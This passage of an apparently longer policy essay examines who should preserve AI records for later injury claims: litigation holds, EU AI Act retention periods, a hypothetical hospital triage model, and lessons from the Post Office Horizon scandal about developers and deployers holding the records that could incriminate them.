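American courts, by contrast, expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Lawyers call the resulting instruction to stop deleting evidence a "litigation hold". The 2025 order in the copyright case against OpenAI required the company to keep all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations that users had asked it to erase, which it normally removed within 30 days, and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

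The order overrode routine deletion, but it also preserved the private conversations of a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The triage developer foresaw no lawsuit when it closed, so it had no reason to place a legal hold on its records.

### Keeping the evidence but not the rest

A sealed copy could often satisfy both duties. After a deletion order, the company would destroy every copy it could use or sell, and an independent custodian would keep one encrypted copy that only a court could open. The FTC would have to allow this in the order, though its orders commonly make exceptions for data that a law or court requires a company to keep. The sealed copy would still contain traces of the data that people wanted deleted. That may be acceptable for a chatbot whose conversations could have injured someone, but it is much harder to justify for a facial-recognition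 model like Everalbum's, because the main wrong there was how the company obtained and used the photos, which other records can prove.

Redaction works well for the triage model, which can score patients without their names. The log could replace each name with a code, and the hospital could hold the key. An expert could then test the model on thousands of cases without learning who the patients were. Chat logs are harder to redact because people describe their families, schools and illnesses in the conversation. In the OpenAI case, the court later ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, a tiny fraction of the total, with identifying details removed. Such a sample can show how a chatbot usually behaves, but an injured user still needs their own conversation.

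Sometimes a few numbers are good evidence of a flaw and identify nobody. In the earlier hospital network example, the model missed about 1,000 of 3,000 urgent patients in one group and 600 of 3,000 in the others. The developer could keep those four numbers with the date and the model version, then delete the sensitive data behind them, as Article 4a requires. However, a later expert would then be unable to check the count.

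Time limits should also differ by type of record. A developer could keep coded patient logs for ten years and test reports for 25, since the reports contain little or no personal data and take up almost no space. A single limit would be simpler, but it would mean either keeping patient data for too long or deleting test reports too soon.

### What would be left in year 8?

Suppose a German developer first supplies its triage model in mid-December 2027, just after the AI Act's rules begin to apply, so that year 8 is 2035. The table compares this developer with an American one that supplies only American hospitals, and counts only what AI laws require.

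| Record | German developer | American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the patient's score in year 2 | Required for at least six months, so possibly gone by year 3 | Not required |
| Test reports, including accuracy for her group | Required until December 2037, with the liquidator responsible after year 4 | Not required |
| Sensitive data used to check for bias | Deleted, if the developer relied on Article 4a | Not required |
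| Weights of the year-2 model | Not required | Not required |
| Emails about whether to run a test | Not required | Not required |

The American column is empty because the laws in California and New York cover only frontier models, which are far larger than a small triage model.

A launch a few weeks earlier would have changed the German patient's position. If the developer had launched the same model in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned it, the AI Act would not have required the test reports either, though medical-device law has its own ten-year rule. If the system was intended for public authorities, the developer would still have had to comply by August 2030. But the patient's visit was in 2029, so the file might describe a later version than the one that scored her.

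With luck, the hospital's medical notes would show the score and the liquidator's file would show how the developer had tested the model. Together, these records might prove that the developer had skipped an obvious check. But an expert could not use them to find out whether a model without the flaw would have sent this patient to a doctor sooner.

The duty to keep the file could also end before the deadline for bringing a claim. European law can give people with slow-developing injuries 25 years to sue, but Article 18 requires the documents to be kept for only ten. Someone whose illness appeared in year 15 could still be in time to sue, but the liquidator could lawfully have thrown away the test reports five years earlier.

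## Should developers, deployers, regulators or third parties hold the records?

A longer retention period helps an injured person only if whoever keeps the records is willing to produce them. The EU's AI Act leaves the main file with the developer, even though the file may reveal the developer's mistakes. A law could instead give the records to the deployer, a regulator, or an independent repository with no stake in the claim.

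The Horizon scandal at the British Post Office is the best evidence of what developers and deployers do with records that could hurt them. Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI. Both companies responsible for it stayed in business and most of the evidence survived, but some wrongly convicted people waited more than fifteen years for that evidence to come out.

### Who had the Horizon evidence

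ICL, a British company, designed Horizon to calculate how much cash and stock each Post Office branch should have. The Post Office introduced it across its branches in 2000. Fujitsu already owned part of ICL and absorbed the rest in about 2002, according to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021). Fujitsu then ran Horizon under contract. The Post Office was therefore the deployer, and Fujitsu was the developer's successor.

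When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office made the branch's sub-postmaster repay it. It also prosecuted an estimated 736 people for theft, fraud and false accounting between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024). The Court of Appeal (2021) later quashed 39 of the convictions. In all 39 cases, Horizon's figures had been the only evidence that any money was missing.

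Fujitsu had the records that could have tested those figures. Its audit data included every keystroke made on Horizon in a branch. Its engineers also wrote a report on each fault that reached them and kept a Known Error Log. The Post Office had a contractual right to all of this, but as far as the Court of Appeal knew, it disclosed no fault reports or log entries in any of the 42 prosecutions under review. In 2009, the year before a jury convicted Seema Misra, her lawyers asked for audit data. Post Office staff objected to the cost, because the contract limited how many requests they could make each year.

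Josephine Hamilton called the Horizon helpdesk 26 times in less than three years. The Post Office charged her with theft even though its own investigator had found no evidence that she stole anything. It dropped the charge after she pleaded guilty to false accounting, on condition that she repaid £36,644.89 and did not blame the computer. The audit data for her branch was on a disc, but nobody examined it for software errors, and the complete data no longer exists.

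### How the facts came out

*Computer Weekly* reported problems with Horizon in 2009, but the decisive evidence emerged only after hundreds of sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together. In April 2016 their lawyers asked for the Known Error Log by name. The Post Office's solicitors replied that such documents, "if they exist", were not relevant. In 2017 the Post Office told the High Court that the log belonged to Fujitsu and concerned minor matters, such as a printer that worked if someone kicked it.

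The judge, Fraser (2019), explained in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* that both statements were wrong. The contract gave the Post Office access to the log, and the log covered errors that could change branch accounts. The Post Office said in its defence that it had understood the log to be a set of working notes, which normally belong to the professional who writes them. It also pointed out that it had offered in September 2017 to let the sub-postmasters' computer expert inspect the log. Fraser gave it credit for that offer, which ended the deadlock.

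The expert read the log at Fujitsu's offices that November and found references to the separate fault reports. The Post Office disclosed more than 218,000 of these reports two weeks before the experts' reports were due. About 5,000 more log entries arrived in October 2019, after the trial had ended. Fujitsu had told the Post Office that it had not kept them.

Before the lawsuit, the Post Office had acknowledged two bugs in Horizon. Fraser found 25 that could have affected branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had lasting effects on those accounts. One went undiscovered for five years and affected 88 branches. Fraser concluded that the court would not have learned the extent of the errors if everyone had accepted Fujitsu's description of the log. In 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions.

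### Why neither company was a safe custodian

A deployer that has relied on a system for years has its own decisions to defend. Each conviction gave the Post Office another reason not to investigate Horizon. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, who was responsible for branch accounting at the Post Office, warned in a report on the criticisms of Horizon that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court. He also warned that any sign that it doubted its own system would halt current prosecutions and raise questions about past ones.

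A hospital does not prosecute its patients, so its motive would usually be weaker. But if the triage hospital found the flaw in year 8, it could face claims from every patient in the affected group it had treated as non-urgent, and it would have to explain why it had not looked sooner.

Fujitsu had a contract and a reputation to protect. *Prosecutions and Appeals* (2021) refers to evidence that Fujitsu sometimes recorded faults as users' mistakes. In 2001 engineers from Royal Mail, then part of the same group as the Post Office, saw Horizon produce "phantom" transactions in a branch, but Fujitsu still blamed the operators. The records could also cost Fujitsu money. In 2026 a parliamentary committee urged it to make an immediate interim payment to support sub-postmasters, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

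Fujitsu could also insert or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction could look like the sub-postmaster's own. An AI developer with the only copy of a log could alter it in the same way, as could a company that buys the developer's business.

The Post Office argued on appeal that it had been entitled to trust Fujitsu's assurances, at least in the early years. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because sub-postmasters had reported unexplained losses from the start and the Post Office could have obtained the facts. A deployer's right to see the developer's records is of little use if the deployer chooses not to exercise it.

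A custodian should copy the records that engineers already use instead of relying on reports that a company writes specially for outsiders. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister, advised the Post Office to gather everything it knew about Horizon's faults in one place, so that it could disclose it to defendants. The Post Office began a weekly conference call. After three calls, Clarke heard that someone had ordered the destruction of minutes from one of them, and that some staff did not want minutes at all. The Known Error Log lasted much longer, probably because Fujitsu's engineers needed it to do their jobs.

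### The four custodians compared

| | Developer or its buyer | Deployer | Regulator | Independent repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Poor for a start-up; a buyer may discard old versions | Good for a large hospital, poor for a small firm | Good, though its priorities can change | Good only with advance funding |
| Access to the facts | Best for tests, weights and known errors | Best for logs and what happened to people | Only what companies send | Only what companies deposit |
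| Motive to conceal | Strong | Strong if it could be sued | Weak, unless it approved the model | Weak, unless the developer chooses and pays it |
| Security | Strong at the best developers, uneven elsewhere | Uneven | Uneven, and an attractive target | Can be strong, but adds another target |
| Confidentiality | Trade secrets stay inside the company | Patients' data stays where it already is | Officials or public-records laws may expose data | Depends on the contract and the courts |
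| Cost | Lowest | Low for logs | Falls on taxpayers unless companies pay fees | Highest |
| Access for victims | Usually needs a lawsuit | Patients can often get their own records | Usually no right of access | Whatever the deposit agreement allows |

The main argument for leaving records with the developer is security. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) want outside testers to see much more of the most advanced models. But they would often give testers access through an interface instead of handing over the weights, because a leak could expose the company's designs or help criminals bypass its safeguards.

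This argument assumes that the developer still exists, because someone has to run the interface. One promising tool is the secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which outsiders can test a model without seeing it. Charnock and colleagues note that it still requires every party to be online at the same time. If the developer is one of those parties, the enclave stops working when the developer dissolves.

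EU lawmakers made deployers responsible for the logs they control. Deployers also have the records of what happens to people afterwards, and they are usually the only practical custodians of those records, since moving every patient's data elsewhere would create new privacy risks. But Horizon is a strong reason not to let deployers hold the only evidence that a log is complete.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose bill would have the Department of Energy test dangerous models, want the government to hold the records. Kierans and colleagues want a federal body to certify developers' safety practices. They point to aviation, where software makers must document their work in enough detail for the authorities to audit it. A regulator is likely to outlive a start-up and usually doesn't have to pay damages. But it may not want to discover that it approved a bad model. Kierans and colleagues cite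 a study which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

Escrow companies, which profit from independent repositories, make the commercial case for them. Charnock and colleagues give a research reason to keep old models, arguing that outsiders cannot repeat earlier tests unless they still have access to the same version after an update replaces it. A repository could provide that access and also preserve evidence for claims. It would lose much of its independence if developers could choose the least demanding custodian, as they might if each paid its own. PIP, the breast-implant maker, chose and paid its certifier, and this arrangement did not protect patients.

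One incident from the Horizon trial supports having an outside party hold the records. The Post Office told the court that Royal Mail, by then a separate company, had refused to provide some audit documents. Nobody had actually asked Royal Mail for them, and it readily produced them when someone did.

### Rules that name the next holder

Someone else may have to take over the records from whoever holds them first. American law addresses this for three other kinds of record, in workplace-safety regulation 29 CFR 1910.1020, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on radioactive materials, and section 351 of the Bankruptcy Code.

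| Records | Trigger | Next holder | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' exposure to toxic substances, and their medical records | The employer is going out of business | The successor employer, if there is one | 30 years for exposure records; employment plus 30 years for most medical records |
| Disposal, release and contamination records for certain radioactive materials | The licence is about to end, or passes to another company | The regulator when the licence ends; the new licensee after a transfer | A new licensee keeps them until the licence ends; the rule sets no period for the regulator |
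| Patient records of a bankrupt health care business | The trustee cannot afford the storage that the law requires | The patient or, where the law allows, an insurer; then any federal agency willing to take them | 365 days to claim them, after which the trustee asks federal agencies and destroys what nobody accepts |

The workplace rule suits slow injuries well because it requires employers to keep records for thirty years, long enough for many occupational cancers to appear, and lets workers get free copies without suing. But an employer that closes without a successor has to notify only its current workers of their right of access, at least three months before closing. It does not have to notify former workers, who may be the first to fall ill. Until 2011, employers had to send some of these records to a federal research institute.

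The nuclear rule is the best model for an AI developer. It covers both transfers and closures, and it requires the licensee to hand over the records before its licence ends, while the licensee still has staff who can find them. The triage developer needed no licence, so a similar rule for AI would need a different trigger, such as the certificate that dissolves the company.

Section 351 would have done little for the triage patient. It covers businesses that treat patients, so it might protect the hospital's logs but not the software developer's records. Even if it had covered the developer, she would have had a year to claim a record that she did not yet know was important. Federal agencies may refuse the records, so they can still be destroyed because a bankrupt company lacks the money to keep them.

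### Splitting the records

No single custodian does well on every criterion, so one option is to give each type of record to the organisation best placed to keep it.

| Custodian | What it keeps | Main reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Usage logs | It already has the data and knows the people affected | It may delete or change logs that could be used against it |
| Regulator | Evaluation records, and hashes of each model version | It should outlast the developer | It may not notice that a report is false or missing |
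| Secure repository | Weights, with the software needed to run them | It can let experts test the model without handing it over | It needs money and strong security for many years |

In year 8 the triage patient could investigate her score even if the developer no longer existed. She would first get the log of her visit from the hospital. The log would contain her score and the hash, a short code identifying the exact model version. The regulator would provide the developer's test reports and confirm which version had that hash. Her expert would then send her case, and thousands of others, to the repository, which would run the old model on them and return the scores.

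The hospital could still tamper with its logs. To make tampering detectable, it could calculate a hash of each day's logs and send only the hash to the regulator, which would learn nothing about the patients. If someone later changed an entry, the logs would no longer match the hash. This would not reveal a false entry made before the hospital calculated the hash, so it would not have caught every false entry in a system like Horizon.

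Horizon also shows a gap in this division of records. The most important evidence was the developer's list of known errors, which is not a usage log, a formal test or a set of weights. An AI developer should send the regulator copies of its own list of known errors and its incident reports as engineers update them. Otherwise the developer could test a model properly before release, discover a flaw a year later, and close without having told the regulator.

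Splitting the records also makes it more likely that some will be lost. Suppose three custodians each hold one part, and each has a 10 per cent chance of losing it within ten years. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three parts survive is 73 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if one equally reliable custodian keeps everything. A second copy of each part, with the same risk, would raise the 73 per cent to 97 per cent. Splitting therefore makes sense mainly to protect against concealment and misuse, and each custodian needs a backup and a named successor.

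### Can a regulator cope, and can anyone trust it?

A regulator could easily store the records. Ten thousand test reports of 20 megabytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which costs less than $5 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Reading the records is much harder. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, with a staff devoted to the task, assessed 30 models in two years. No regulator could examine every triage tool, chatbot and hiring program that closely.

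But a custodian need not re-test each model. It has to check that the required documents have arrived, that the files open and that the hashes match, and software can do most of this. With only these checks, a regulator might hold proof of the triage flaw for years without noticing, but the patient would still be better off than if the proof had disappeared in year 4.

Leaks are a more serious objection. In 2016 hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and traders made more than $4 million using the unpublished company results stolen from it. Under split custody, a thief who broke into the AI regulator's records would find test reports and lists of errors, but no model weights or patients' names. Some error reports could still help an attacker if other hospitals used the same model, so the regulator would have to protect these more carefully than old test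 results.

The repository would be the most valuable target for attackers. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, consulted 39 experts on the security risks of giving outside testers access to closed models. The risks they identify include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the work is finished. Many of the remedies are ordinary good practice, such as giving each expert only the access the task needs, for a limited time. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that deactivate automatically, records of everything a visitor does, and supervised reading rooms.

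These measures would probably be enough for a small triage model. For the most capable general-purpose models, it would be safer to leave the weights with the developer while it is in business, give the regulator the hash, and decide in advance which secure facility would receive the weights if the developer closed. The injured person would have to trust the developer not to delete old versions in the meantime, though the hash would at least prevent it from substituting another model.

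Governments may also misuse or neglect the records. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2025 the US government refocused its AI testing centre on national security, including the risks of rival countries' systems. An office with that mission might neglect a file on a hospital triage tool. A hostile official might also search a chatbot company's files for political conversations, or release test results selectively to damage a company that had criticised the government. Keeping conversations away from the regulator removes the greatest danger. To limit other misuse, the law could require a court order before officials use the records for anything except safety and injury claims.

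The trade-secret objection depends on how much an expert needs to see. Both 2026 papers distinguish three levels:

- **Black-box access:** the expert submits inputs and sees outputs.
- **Grey-box access:** the expert also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities behind its answers.
- **White-box access:** the expert can examine everything, including the weights.

Black-box access would be enough to show that the triage model missed more urgent patients in one group than in others, and it reveals little about the model's design. Charnock and colleagues warn that with grey-box access, even the probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and structure. However, black-box tests are worse at explaining why an error happened. If the cause was in dispute, a judge could let a few experts study the weights and training records under a confidentiality order.

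The objection is also weaker once the developer has gone and nobody has bought the triage model, because secrecy no longer protects a business. The patient's need for the evidence should then come first. A company that bought the model and still sells it does have a real secret to protect.
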